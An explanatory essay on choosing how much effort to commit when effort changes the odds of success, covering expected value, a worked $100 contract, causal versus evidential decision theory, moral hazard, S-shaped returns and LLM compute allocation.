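# How much to commit when effort changes the odds of success

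## What changes when effort affects the chance of success

Many projects either succeed or fail, and the chance of success depends partly on how much someone puts into them. A company that spends more on looking for a new drug is more likely to find one that works. A salvage firm is more likely to find a wreck if it keeps its ships at sea for another month, and a computer program is more likely to find a proof if it searches longer. The choice of how much to commit is therefore circular, because the sensible amount depends on odds that the amount itself changes. Economists, statisticians and philosophers have worked on parts of this problem, some since the Second World War.

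Most of that work starts from expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a lottery over holidays. If a trip to Cardiff is worth 1 to someone and a trip to Amsterdam is worth 0, then a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam is worth 3/4. Orthodox decision theory recommends the option with the highest expected value, where "value" means value to the person choosing, which need not be proportional to money. The rule needs a probability for every outcome. In a lottery, these probabilities are given, and the player can't change them.

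### A coin and a research project

Betting on a coin is the simplest case of fixed odds. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were students of economics and finance or young finance professionals. The coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, as stated in bold in the instructions, and players could bet any amount of their balance on each flip.

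A $5 bet on heads in this game has an expected gain of 0.6 × $5 − 0.4 × $5 = $1, and a bet of the whole $25 has an expected gain of $5. Every dollar bet on heads adds the same 20 cents, because a larger bet increases the possible win and loss but doesn't change the odds. Expected dollars alone therefore favour betting everything on every flip, and the only reason to bet less is risk. Eighteen of the 61 players bet everything on a single flip at some point, and 28% of all players went bust.

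A laboratory that doubles its budget for a project raises the probability of success. The larger budget doesn't increase the prize, and the laboratory doesn't get the money back if the project succeeds. Economists call this endogenous uncertainty. *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (Gupta, 2026) gives as its first example a firm whose spending on research and development affects the probability of a technological breakthrough. Gupta separates the direct effect that changing an action has on the payoff from its indirect effect through the probabilities. For the laboratory, spending one more dollar directly lowers the payoff by a dollar, whatever the outcome, and indirectly makes the prize a little more likely. A larger bet on a coin toss has only the direct effect, because it doesn't change the odds.

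A probability is act-dependent if it varies with what the agent does, where the agent is the person, firm or program making the choice. The term follows Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* (2008), where actions are things like time and effort that a person may use to influence what happens. In one of Karni's examples, a patient whose blood test shows a worrying cholesterol level takes up diet and exercise, and also buys life insurance. Diet and exercise lower the chance of a heart attack. The insurance policy is a bet on the patient's health that determines who receives what in each outcome, but in Karni's model it doesn't change that chance.

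Past results also mean different things in the two settings. The coin's bias is known and its flips are independent, so, as Haghani and Dewey point out, a sensible stake depends on the player's current balance and not on the pattern of earlier flips. A researcher's failed attempts, by contrast, are evidence about whether further effort is worthwhile. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) examines why that evidence is hard to interpret. Ten failed attempts may mean that the approach is flawed, which favours trying something else, or that the approach is sound and the problem is hard, which favours carrying on.

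### A contract worth $100

Suppose a client offers a contractor $100 for solving a task and nothing for a failed attempt. The contractor thinks the task is solvable with probability 0.8. If it is solvable, the contractor finds the solution at a constant rate of 1/20 per dollar of work. If it is not, no amount of work will help.

Effort is everything the contractor puts into the task and does not get back, including money, working time and computation. Its total, measured in dollars for convenience, is x. A stake on a coin flip is not effort in this sense, because a bettor who wins gets it back.

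The "constant rate" needs a little unpacking. It means that, on a solvable task, every small slice of spending has the same chance of turning up the solution as any other slice of that size, however many have already failed. A ten-cent slice has a chance of about 1 in 200. The solution then costs $20 on average, but luck makes a large difference: half of all solvable tasks give way within the first $14, and about one in twelve is still unsolved after $50. For x dollars to fail, every slice must fail, and multiplying all those chances of failure together gives exp(−x/20), where exp is the exponential function. The chance of finding the solution to a solvable task is therefore 1 − exp(−x/20). Since the task is solvable only with probability 0.8, the overall chance of success is

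p(x) = 0.8 (1 − exp(−x/20)).

The success curve, p(x), gives the probability of success for each amount of effort x. It starts at zero, climbs steeply, and then flattens out as it approaches 0.8. It stays below 1 because the task may have no solution. If V is the prize, here $100, the expected net payoff is V × p(x) − x, the expected prize less the effort.

| Effort x | Chance of success p(x) | Expected prize | Expected net payoff |
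|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $10 | 0.315 | $31.48 | $21.48 |
| $20 | 0.506 | $50.57 | $30.57 |
| $30 | 0.621 | $62.15 | $32.15 |
| $50 | 0.734 | $73.43 | $23.43 |
| $80 | 0.785 | $78.53 | −$1.47 |

These figures assume that the contractor commits all of x in advance and pays it even if the solution turns up after the first dollar. A contractor who can stop once the solution is found will spend less than x on average, and so will do better than the last column shows.

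The first $10 of effort adds about $31 to the expected prize, while the $30 that takes the contractor from $50 to $80 adds only about $5. The net payoff therefore rises, levels off and then falls as effort increases. Of the amounts listed, $30 gives the highest net payoff. Spending $80 gives the best chance of success but the worst net payoff, a small expected loss. With the coin, expected gain changes in a straight line with the size of the bet, so it is always highest at one end, either betting nothing or betting everything. Here the best amount is somewhere in between, so the contractor has to compare different amounts to find it.

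The marginal return is the rise in expected payoff from one more dollar of effort, before subtracting that dollar. It equals the prize times the slope of the success curve. In this example, after x dollars of effort have been spent, the marginal return is 4 × exp(−x/20) dollars per dollar. That is $4 at the start, $1.47 at x = 20 and 33 cents at x = 50.

The other measure is the success rate per dollar, which statisticians call the hazard rate. It is the chance that the next dollar brings success, given that none has come so far. It also starts at 4% per dollar, but after $20 without success it is about 3%, while the slope of the success curve at that point is only about 1.5%. The slope is lower because it gives the chance, as judged before any money is spent, that the twenty-first dollar will bring success. In about half of the possible cases, the contractor finds the solution within the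 first $20, so another dollar would add nothing. The success rate per dollar applies to a contractor who has spent the $20 and still has no solution.

This rate falls even though the work proceeds at a constant rate, because each dollar spent without success is evidence that the task can't be solved. Imagine 100 such contracts, 80 with solvable tasks and 20 without. After $20 of work on each, about 51 have paid out. Of the 49 that remain, 29 are solvable and 20 are not, so the chance that an unsolved task is solvable has dropped from 80% to about 60%. After $50 it is about 25%. Throughout, the chance that the next dollar of work will solve a solvable task stays the same.

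### Where the example comes from

The contract is a simplified version of a model that economists use for experiments with an uncertain payoff. In *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004), each player divides a resource between a safe option with a known return and a risky one. (Economists call such a choice a "bandit", after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine.) If the risky option is good, it pays out at random times, at a rate proportional to the resource that the player puts in, and if it is bad, it never pays. The paper's examples are health authorities deciding how many patients should receive a new drug and oil companies deciding how much to spend on an unexplored site. Players gradually become more pessimistic about the risky option while it pays nothing, and the first payout proves that it is good.

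Wu keeps that structure, and a single breakthrough ends the game, as it ends the contract. With a prior chance of 0.8 that an approach is valid and a success rate of 1/20, Wu's formula for the probability of no breakthrough after a given effort is exactly 1 − p(x). Unlike the contractor, who has one approach and knows its rate, Wu's solver can spend resources to think of a new approach and does not know how fast a valid one should produce results.

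The same curve is a standard tool in search theory, which began when a US Navy research group needed to find enemy submarines efficiently during the Second World War. According to Hong (2023), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, 1 − exp(−αy) is among the functions that searchers use most often for the chance that effort y detects a target that is in the area. The rate α depends on the sensor. A searcher multiplies the chance of detection by the probability that the target is in the area. The product has the same form as p(x), with 0.8 as the probability that the target is in the area and 1/20 as α.

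Hong treats the sensor's performance as objective, because physics or repeated testing can settle it, but treats the probability for the location as somebody's judgement. A search plan that is the best possible by that judgement may not give the best chance of finding the target where it really is. The contractor's 0.8 is also a judgement, and in most research so is the rate, since nobody has repeated the same project enough times to measure it. The table's arithmetic is exact, but a real contractor would have to estimate both inputs.

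Malaysia has a contract of this kind, a "no-find, no-fee" agreement with the marine robotics company Ocean Infinity to look for the wreckage of Flight MH370, the airliner that vanished in 2014 with 239 people on board. The company will receive $70 million only if it finds the wreckage, as ABC News' *Malaysia extends search for MH370 for another year, keeping families’ hopes alive* (2026) reported in June. A large multinational search had already failed to locate the aircraft, and the company's own private search in 2018 found nothing. The present site covers 15,000 square kilometres of the southern Indian Ocean, of which about 7,400 remained to be searched when the government extended the agreement to June 2027. By then the company had temporarily moved its main search equipment to other paying work. In December the transport ministry announced that the search was resuming, according to ABC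 News' *Malaysia resumes search for MH370 airliner missing for 12 years* (2026).

### Three questions

The contractor and the search company both have to decide how much to put in. If the contractor must choose an amount at the start, the table narrows the choice to around $30. This applies only if the contractor cares about expected dollars and can afford to lose the whole amount.

People deciding how much to commit must also decide when to give up. Few projects require the whole budget in advance. Someone who can watch the results come in may do better with a stopping rule, a condition set beforehand for abandoning the work. The success rate per dollar then matters more than the slope of the success curve, and the best point at which to quit may differ from the best amount to commit before seeing any results.

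Money already spent is a sunk cost, which no present choice can recover, but the results of spending it are evidence for the next decision. Suppose that the contractor has spent $40 without finding a solution. That failure cuts the chance that the task is solvable from 80% to about 35%. Ocean Infinity likewise cannot recover what it spent on its 2018 search, but the empty stretches of seabed help to show where the aircraft is not.

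We can separate the spending from the evidence it produced by imagining a second contractor who takes over the unfinished task for free, with all the notes and the same $100 on offer. The second contractor has the same evidence but hasn't spent the $40. If both contractors ought to make the same choice about the next dollar, the $40 matters only for what it revealed. If the first has a good reason to continue that the second lacks, that reason must come from having spent the money. In practice, people sometimes put more into a failing project than its prospects justify, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

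## Write the decision down so that the odds depend on what is done

Decision theorists often write a choice as a table, with a row for each act, a column for each state of the world, and an outcome in each cell. For the $100 contract, "success" and "failure" look like the natural columns. Suppose the contractor must either spend $30 or do nothing.

| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $30 | $70 | −$30 |
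| Spend nothing | $100 | $0 |

Doing nothing leaves the contractor $30 better off in both columns. An act that is better than another in every state dominates it, and choosing a dominated act looks like an obvious mistake. The table therefore seems to show that the contractor shouldn't work. The argument doesn't depend on the size of the prize, so it would apply equally to a contract worth a million dollars.

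The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who decides not to study for an exam, reasoning that studying is wasted effort for someone who is going to pass and also for someone who is going to fail. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same example to show that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts.

### Why the dominance argument fails

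Let q be the probability of success. If q is the same for both acts, doing nothing has an expected payoff of 100q dollars, and spending $30 has an expected payoff of 100q − 30 dollars. Spending is therefore $30 worse whatever q is. Dominance is normally useful because it gives the right answer even to someone who has no idea what q is.

In the contract, q is zero if the contractor does nothing and about 0.62 if they spend $30. The expected payoff is therefore $32.15 for spending $30, as before, and zero for doing nothing. The $100 in the table is the payment for a task solved without any work, which cannot happen here. More generally, spending x is better than spending nothing if V × (p(x) − p(0)) is greater than x. With a $100 prize, spending $30 is better only if it raises the chance of success by more than 30 percentage points.

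Wells, in *Evidence and Rationalization*, derives the same kind of condition for a smoker who believes that smoking causes cancer. Smoking gives a small pleasure δ whether or not the smoker gets cancer, and cancer brings a large loss γ. With "cancer" and "no cancer" as the columns, smoking dominates. When each row has its own probabilities, not smoking is better if smoking raises the probability of cancer by more than δ/γ. In the contract, the corresponding ratio is 30/100.

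Dominance reasoning is safe when the agent's choice doesn't change the probabilities of the states. The contractor can therefore either keep the two columns and use different probabilities in each row, or find new columns whose probabilities don't depend on effort.

### Different probabilities for each act

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1965 that an agent should weight each outcome by the probability of the state conditional on the act:

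EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s).

Here EU is expected utility, a is the act, s runs over the states, and u is the value of the outcome. The conditional probability P(s | a) is the probability that a and s are both true, divided by the probability that a is true. If P(success | spend x) equals p(x), the contractor's expected utility under the formula is V × p(x) − x, as in the first section.

A conditional probability measures how strongly one thing is evidence for another, so philosophers call Jeffrey's approach evidential decision theory. But one thing can be evidence for another without influencing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a coin of unknown bias lands heads, which is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, even though the first toss doesn't affect the second. Causal decision theory counts only the influence an act has on the outcome.

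Robert Stalnaker suggested one way to do this in a 1972 letter to the philosopher David Lewis. In place of P(s | a), he used the probability of the statement "if I did a, then s would happen". This can be awkward when chance is involved, since there may be no fact about how a coin would have landed if someone had tossed it. Brian Skyrms avoided the difficulty by separating the factors that the agent cannot influence, K, from those that the agent can, C:

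EU(a) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K and a) × u(C, K, a).

In the contract, K is whether the task is solvable and C is whether the contractor succeeds. Effort can't make an unsolvable task solvable, so P(K) stays at 0.8 for every budget. Multiplying 0.8 by the chance of solving a solvable task gives p(x) again, so Jeffrey's and Skyrms's formulas agree in this case.

### When hard work is a sign of a hard task

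The two formulas can give different answers if people work hardest on the hardest tasks. Suppose a firm handles 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, each with a $100 prize, and effort affects the chance of success as follows.

| | Spend $10 | Spend $30 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 80% | 90% |
| Hard task | 20% | 60% |

The firm's contractors can usually tell easy tasks from hard ones. They spend $10 on 90 of the easy tasks and 10 of the hard ones, and $30 on the rest. This is sensible, because $10 has the higher expected net payoff on an easy task and $30 does on a hard one. On average, 74 of the 100 tasks that get $10 succeed, compared with 63 of the 100 that get $30. In the firm's records, extra effort is therefore associated with a lower success rate, even though it improves the odds on both kinds of task.

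Now suppose a new contractor can't tell easy tasks from hard ones and thinks the two equally likely. Spending $10 would give a 50% chance of success and an expected net payoff of $40. Spending $30 would give a 75% chance and $45, so $30 is better. If the contractor used the success rates in the records instead, the expected net payoff would appear to be $64 for spending $10 and $33 for spending $30, so $10 would look much better.

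A follower of Jeffrey need not make this mistake. The probabilities in Jeffrey's formula are the contractor's own, given everything the contractor knows. A contractor who has no evidence about the difficulty, and who sets the budget by arithmetic, has no reason to treat that budget as a sign of a hard task. Both theories then recommend $30. They disagree if the contractor suspects that an urge to keep working comes from a half-noticed sense that the task is hard. Spending $30 is then evidence that the task is hard, even though it still improves the odds.

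Philosophers study this conflict through Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and another that visibly contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Evidential theory recommends taking one box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is there. Causal theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the box. Defenders of taking one box reply that people who do so end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality.

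Wells raises a different objection, using the example of a student who would rather not study. If the student learned that studying doesn't help, it would be reasonable to stop. But the student shouldn't be able to arrange in advance, with certainty, that not studying will become the rational choice. Wells argues that evidential theory sometimes permits this and is therefore false.

The contractor can choose without settling Newcomb's problem. Spending only $10 would not make a hard task any easier, so there seems to be little reason to give up better odds just to avoid evidence that the task is hard. We should therefore read p(x) as the chance of success if the contractor were to spend x. The success rate among people who chose to spend x may be quite different, so anyone estimating p(x) from past projects has to account for why some received more effort.

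### States that effort does not affect

The other repair is to change the columns so that each stands for a possible value of W, the amount of work, in dollars, that the task needs. W is infinite if the task can't be solved. The contractor doesn't know W, and working doesn't change it. Spending x brings success if W is at most x and failure otherwise.

| | W up to $10 | W from $10 to $30 | W from $30 to $50 | W over $50, or no solution | Expected net payoff |
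|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.315 | 0.307 | 0.113 | 0.266 | |
| Spend $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Spend $10 | $90 | −$10 | −$10 | −$10 | $21.48 |
| Spend $30 | $70 | $70 | −$30 | −$30 | $32.15 |
| Spend $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 | −$50 | $23.43 |

The same probabilities now apply to every row, and no act dominates another. Each of the four budgets is best in exactly one column. Doing nothing is best only if the task needs more than $50 of work or has no solution.

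The expected payoffs are the same as before because p(x) is the probability that W, the work the task needs, is at most x. The success curve is therefore the cumulative distribution function of W. For example, spending $30 brings success whenever W is $30 or less, which has probability 0.315 + 0.307 = 0.62.

This table fits the framework that the statistician Leonard Savage set out in *The Foundations of Statistics* in 1954. Savage treated an act as a function that gives a consequence for each state, and gave the states the same probabilities whatever the act. That formula goes wrong when the states are "success" and "failure". But Wells notes that Savage meant the states to be something close to what Lewis later called dependency hypotheses, which are complete accounts of how the things an agent cares about depend on what the agent does. "This task needs $24 of work" is a hypothesis of that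 kind. On this reading, Savage's theory was an early form of causal decision theory.

Two attempts at the same task might need different amounts of work, so W has to account for luck in the search as well as the difficulty of the task. A computer program with a fixed sequence of random numbers needs a definite amount of computation to produce the answer. There may be no such definite amount for a person hoping for an idea, and in that case it may be better to use Skyrms's formula, which needs only the chance of success on a solvable task.

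Karni (2017), in *States of nature and the nature of states*, gives a general method for constructing states that actions don't affect. A state is a list that assigns one consequence to every available action. With four budgets and two results, success or failure, there are 2⁴ = 16 such lists. In the contract, spending nothing never works and spending more never turns success into failure, so only four lists are possible. These are the four columns of the table.

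Nobody observes a whole list. In Karni's example, a patient who has an operation at one hospital can't find out how the same operation would have gone at another. A contractor who spends $30 without success likewise learns only that the task needs more than $30 of work or has no solution.

There is also a technical drawback. Savage's theory assumes that the agent can compare every function from states to consequences, including functions that match no possible act. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* (Schipper 2016) counts these functions for someone who chooses whether to own a firm and will receive $100 or nothing. There are four states and 16 functions, but 12 of them assign to some state a consequence that neither action could produce there. One, for example, assigns $100 to the state where owning and not owning both yield nothing. This is a problem for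 anyone trying to infer a contractor's beliefs from the contractor's choices, because few meaningful choices are left to observe. It makes no difference to a contractor who only wants to choose a budget.

### What bets reveal about beliefs

Economists have mostly studied act-dependent probabilities from the point of view of such an observer, who usually infers another person's beliefs by offering bets. Someone who would rather receive $100 if it rains than $100 if a fair coin lands heads presumably thinks that the chance of rain is above one half. The observer may want to use the other person's judgement, as when a client wants to know how likely a contractor thinks it is that a task can be solved.

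The method can fail when the person can influence the event, a situation economists call moral hazard. The term comes from insurance, where a householder with generous fire cover may take less care and so make a fire more likely. *Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) uses the example of a manager betting on whether a colleague's employee will be promoted. The manager can set the probability of promotion anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4 by recommending the employee or advising against the promotion. A bet that pays $100 if the employee is promoted is therefore worth $75 on average to the manager, and so is a bet that pays $100 if the employee isn't. An observer who assumed the odds were fixed would conclude from these values that promotion and non-promotion each have a 75% chance.

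Another problem arises even when the person betting can't influence the outcome. Their bets depend on how much money is worth to them in each outcome as well as on how likely they think the outcome is. Someone who is indifferent between receiving a dollar if an event happens and receiving a dollar if it doesn't may think the event has a probability of 1/2. Or they may think it has a probability of 1/3 and value a dollar twice as much if it happens, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. Economists call this state-dependent utility. In a 1971 letter to Savage that Karni discusses, Robert Aumann described a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may think her chance of survival is even and still prefer a $100 bet on her survival to a $100 bet on a coin, because the money would mean little to him without her. Savage admitted the difficulty was serious.

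Jacques Drèze, in work published in 1961 and 1987, built the first theory for agents who can influence events. He assumed that exerting influence doesn't itself make the agent worse off and that the observer can't see it. Observers can still detect it by using lotteries. Suppose a manager has complete control over whether an employee is promoted, and a coin flip decides whether the manager wins $100 if the employee is promoted or $100 if the employee isn't. A manager who sees the coin before deciding on the promotion can be sure of winning, while one who must decide first has only an even chance. A strict preference for seeing the coin first is therefore a sign of influence. Drèze also thought that influence could solve the problem of state-dependent utility, because it gives the observer more evidence.

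Edi Karni made the opposite assumptions. His agents choose an action and a bet together, the observer sees both, and the action itself may be costly or unpleasant, like a diet. In *Subjective Expected Utility Theory without States of the World* (2005), he replaced states with "effects", whose probabilities depend on the action, and derived unique probabilities for them. But in *Bayesian Decision Theory and the Representation of Beliefs* (2007), he pointed out that these probabilities were unique only because of an arbitrary choice of scale for utility. A false set of probabilities could explain the same choices if the utilities were distorted to match.

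Karni's solution was to watch what happens when the agent receives new evidence. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, and the possible evidence is varied enough, a false set of probabilities will eventually predict the wrong choice between actions. This test doesn't work in Savage's framework, because the false set still fits the agent's bets after every update. In Karni's later version, the agent plans an action and a bet for each possible piece of evidence. One example is a woman deciding whether to have her ovaries removed after a genetic test. The operation changes her risk of cancer but not whether she has the mutation.

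### Influence that costs nothing

Baccelli combines Drèze's assumptions of free, unobserved influence with Savage's framework, in which the observer sees only choices between bets and takes no probabilities as given. If Π is the set of probability distributions that the agent can bring about, the value of a bet f is

v(f) = max over π in Π of E_π[u(f)].

The agent calculates the bet's expected utility under each distribution in Π and brings about the distribution with the highest expected utility. If effort were free, a contractor would keep working as long as there was any chance of a solution. The chance of success would approach 0.8, and the contract would be worth almost $80.

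Such an agent breaks the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's main axioms. It requires that if two bets pay the same amount whenever an event fails to happen, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. In Baccelli's example, the manager controls whether one employee gets a promotion, while a stranger's employee has an even chance of promotion that the manager can't affect.

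| Bet | Both promoted | Only the stranger's employee | Only the manager's employee | Neither | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 | $0 | $40 | $30 | $45 |
| B | $0 | $50 | $40 | $30 | $40 |
| C | $50 | $0 | $10 | $100 | $50 |
| D | $0 | $50 | $10 | $100 | $75 |

A and B differ only if the stranger's employee gets the promotion, and C and D differ in the same way. Yet the manager prefers A to B and D to C. With A, the manager does best by promoting their own employee. With C and D, the $100 makes it better not to promote that employee, and D also pays $50 if the stranger's employee gets the promotion, while C pays nothing in that case.

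These choices follow a pattern economists already knew. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed that a cautious agent who is unsure of the probabilities should value a bet by its worst expected utility over a set of distributions. Baccelli's formula uses the best expected utility instead. Baccelli obtains axioms for the agent with influence by reversing one axiom in an existing account of the cautious agent. But the observer can't distinguish this agent, from bets alone, from one who has no influence and likes uncertainty.

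Baccelli's first conclusion is that moral hazard and Savage's framework can be compatible, at least for describing the choices that an observer sees. This qualifies the common view that the framework requires the agent's choice not to affect the probabilities of the states. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, wrote in 1999 that the framework makes sense only under that condition, and Peter Wakker's 2010 textbook on prospect theory also imposes it. Baccelli's result keeps Savage's way of describing bets but gives up his single set of probabilities, and it treats the bet and the hidden action as separate, so it doesn't make the argument for doing nothing sound.

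### When influence is costly and hidden

Real effort is usually costly, and its cost affects what bets reveal about the odds. Baccelli gives an example in which making the employee's promotion certain costs the manager the equivalent of $20. A $100 bet on that promotion is then worth $80, more than the $50 value of the same bet on the stranger's employee. If the bets instead pay $50 for a promotion and $40 otherwise, the extra $10 isn't worth the effort, so the first bet is worth only $40, while the bet on the stranger's employee is worth $45. Someone inferring the odds from the manager's choices would therefore conclude that the manager's employee is more likely to be promoted if the bets were large, but less likely if they were small. Similarly, with a prize of only $20, the contractor's first dollar of work would add at most 80 cents to the expected prize, so the contractor wouldn't start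 and the chance of success would be zero.

Sinander (2024), in *Optimism, Overconfidence, and Moral Hazard*, studies the case that Drèze and Karni left out, in which effort is both costly and hidden. An observer who sees enough of the agent's choices between contracts can recover the agent's attitude to risk and the lowest cost at which the agent could bring about each distribution of results. For our contractor, the cost of a chance q of success is −20 × ln(1 − q/0.8) dollars, the inverse of the success curve. A 50% chance costs about $20 and a 75% chance about $55, and no amount of spending can raise the chance to 80%.

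The observer can't determine the cost of effort and its effectiveness separately. Suppose one contractor thinks that an hour of work costs $10 and solves a solvable task at a rate of 1/2 per hour, while another thinks that an hour costs $20 and the rate is 1 per hour. Both get a rate of 1/20 per dollar, so they will accept the same contracts.

Sinander also distinguishes confidence, the belief that one can do a lot to change the result, from optimism, the belief that the result will be good. A more confident agent is more willing to accept pay that depends on results instead of fixed pay. A more optimistic agent is more drawn to contracts that pay extra for good results in particular. The observer can't tell confidence from optimism if all the contracts on offer pay more for better results, as a prize for success does. The observer would also need to see choices involving contracts that pay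 more for worse results.

### Can influence reveal beliefs?

Baccelli also concludes that an agent's ability to influence events does not, in general, solve the problem of state-dependent utility, which qualifies Drèze and Karni's view that it does. Drèze had claimed that an observer could identify the agent's beliefs if the agent could influence the probability of every state. Baccelli gives a counterexample with three states, in which the agent can change all three probabilities but the first and third always remain equal. An agent who believed the third state was always three times as likely as the first would make the same bets if money were worth twice as much as normal in the first state and two-thirds as much as normal in the third. The differences in value would exactly cancel the differences in probability. To rule this out, the agent must be able to vary the probabilities in enough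 independent ways, which is a stronger condition than being able to change each of them.

Baccelli's other argument applies even if the observer can identify every probability. Those probabilities describe what the agent expects to happen after acting, so they combine beliefs about the world with beliefs about the agent's own abilities. Suppose a contractor expects a 62% chance of success from $30 of work. The contractor may think that the task is 80% likely to be solvable and that, if it is, a solution comes at a rate of 1/20 per dollar. But a contractor who is certain that the task is solvable, and expects a slower rate of about 1/31, would also expect a 62% chance. A client who wants to hire somebody else needs to know which of these the contractor believes.

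## Choose the amount for a single attempt

Suppose the contractor with the $100 task must commit the whole budget in advance and cares only about expected dollars. Another dollar is worth adding as long as the marginal return is above $1. Writing p′(x) for the slope of the success curve, the contractor should therefore stop where

V × p′(x) = 1.

In the contract, the marginal return is 4 × exp(−x/20). It equals 1 when exp(−x/20) = 1/4, so the best budget is 20 × ln 4, or about $27.73. At that budget, a solvable task has a 3/4 chance of being solved, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The expected prize is $60 and the expected net payoff is $32.27, which is 12 cents more than with a budget of $30.

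The net payoff changes little near its peak. Any budget between $22 and $34 yields a net payoff within a dollar of the maximum, so moderate errors in the inputs cost little. If the true chance that the task is solvable were 0.6 instead of 0.8, the best budget would be about $22, and a contractor who spent $27.73 would lose only about 76 cents.

For other prizes, the best budget is 20 × ln(V/25). If the prize is $25 or less, the first dollar spent adds at most a dollar to the expected winnings, so the contractor should spend nothing. Above $25, each doubling of the prize adds about $13.86 to the best budget. For a $200 prize, the best budget is $41.59, which gives a 70% chance of success.

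### Likely successes and long shots

The rule depends on the slope of the success curve, not its height. Suppose a grant application already has a 95% chance of winning $100, and spending x dollars on polishing could raise that to 99% at most, with p(x) = 0.95 + 0.04 × (1 − exp(−x/20)). The first dollar adds only 20 cents to the expected prize, so the applicant should spend nothing on polishing.

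Suppose a project has a $1 million prize and p(x) = 0.01 × (1 − exp(−x/1000)). Its chance of success is always below 1%, but the first dollar adds $10 to the expected prize. The best budget is 1,000 × ln 10, or about $2,300. At that budget, the project fails more than 99 times in 100, but its expected net payoff is about $6,700.

A low chance of success isn't by itself a reason to spend more, either. Suppose a language model can try a question several times, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability q. Another attempt after k earlier ones matters only if all k failed, so it adds q × (1 − q)^k to the chance of success. On a question with q = 0.9, successive attempts add 90, 9 and 0.9 percentage points. With q = 0.1, they add 10, 9 and 8.1 points. The best way to divide ten attempts between these two questions is to make two on the easy one and eight on the hard one, which gives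 1.56 correct answers on average, compared with 1.41 for five attempts each. If the hard question were impossible, attempts on it would add nothing, so it should get none.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, used estimates of q to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions, giving each attempt to the question with the largest expected gain. The estimates came from either the model's stated confidence or a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. With either source, the model solved more questions than when every question got the same number of attempts. Knowing how often the model would get a question right was also a better guide than knowing whether a particular answer was right, since a single answer depends partly on luck.

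### When small efforts achieve almost nothing

The contract has diminishing returns from the first dollar, but some projects need a substantial outlay before they have much chance at all. Suppose the success curve is

p(x) = x²/(x² + 400).

This curve is S-shaped. Its slope starts at zero, rises until x is about $11.55, and then falls. Spending $5 gives a 6% chance of success, $10 gives 20%, and $20 gives 50%.

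A budget of x at least breaks even on average if V × p(x) is at least x, so the prize V must be at least x/p(x) = x + 400/x. This threshold is lowest at x = $20, where it equals $40. With a prize below $40, every positive budget loses money on average, and the best budget is zero. At exactly $40, spending $20 breaks even. With a slightly larger prize, the best budget is slightly more than $20, and no prize makes it best to spend a smaller positive amount, such as $5 or $10.

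The slope is 800x/(x² + 400)². For any prize above about $31, two budgets satisfy V × p′(x) = 1.

| Prize | Lower solution | Net payoff | Upper solution | Chance of success | Net payoff | Best budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | $7.37 | −$3.19 | $17.07 | 42% | −$2.32 | $0 |
| $40 | $5.91 | −$2.70 | $20.00 | 50% | $0 | $0 or $20 |
| $50 | $4.40 | −$2.09 | $24.14 | 59% | $5.51 | $24.14 |
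| $100 | $2.04 | −$1.01 | $36.02 | 76% | $40.42 | $36.02 |

At the lower solution, the marginal return is rising through $1, and net payoff is at a local minimum. The contractor has spent the unproductive early dollars and would stop just before the productive ones. At the upper solution, the marginal return is falling through $1, and net payoff is at a local peak. With a $35 prize, that peak is still lower than the payoff from spending nothing.

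With a $50 prize, budgets below $10 therefore lose money on average, and half the best budget earns less than a quarter of the best payoff. In the original contract, a contractor with only $5 to spend would still expect to gain about $12.70.

Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Resource allocation when projects have ranges of increasing returns*, argue that S-shaped curves are common. They suggest that spending $100,000 has virtually no chance of producing a sophisticated invention. They cite a 1983 study by Scherer of 4,274 lines of business, in which the probability of obtaining any patents followed an S-shape as research spending increased. This is suggestive, but businesses that spend more on research may differ in other ways, so the pattern doesn't directly show the effect of raising one firm's budget. The mechanism is clearer for vaccination. The first few vaccinations in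 a town do little to protect everyone else, because plenty of people can still spread the disease. Protection then grows quickly until most people are safe, after which further vaccinations add little.

A similar curve appears in AI training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a language model practises problems and receives rewards for correct answers. They modelled the gain in the share of problems solved as a fixed maximum gain multiplied by 1/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B), where C is the computation used and C_mid is the amount that brings half of the maximum gain. With B = 2 and C_mid = 20, and writing x for C, this factor is x²/(x² + 400). The fitted B for their preferred method was about 2. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of processor time closely predicted the results up to 100,000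 hours.

Khatri and colleagues left out roughly the first 1,500 hours to make the estimates more stable, so the fits support the upper part of the S better than the lower part. Extrapolation can also go wrong. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares an S-shaped law with one in which each doubling of computation brings the same gain. Both fitted the observed range well but diverged beyond it, and which one predicted later results better varied between training runs and tests. Two curves that fit past success rates well can therefore give different estimates of the return on the next dollar, which the spending decision depends on.

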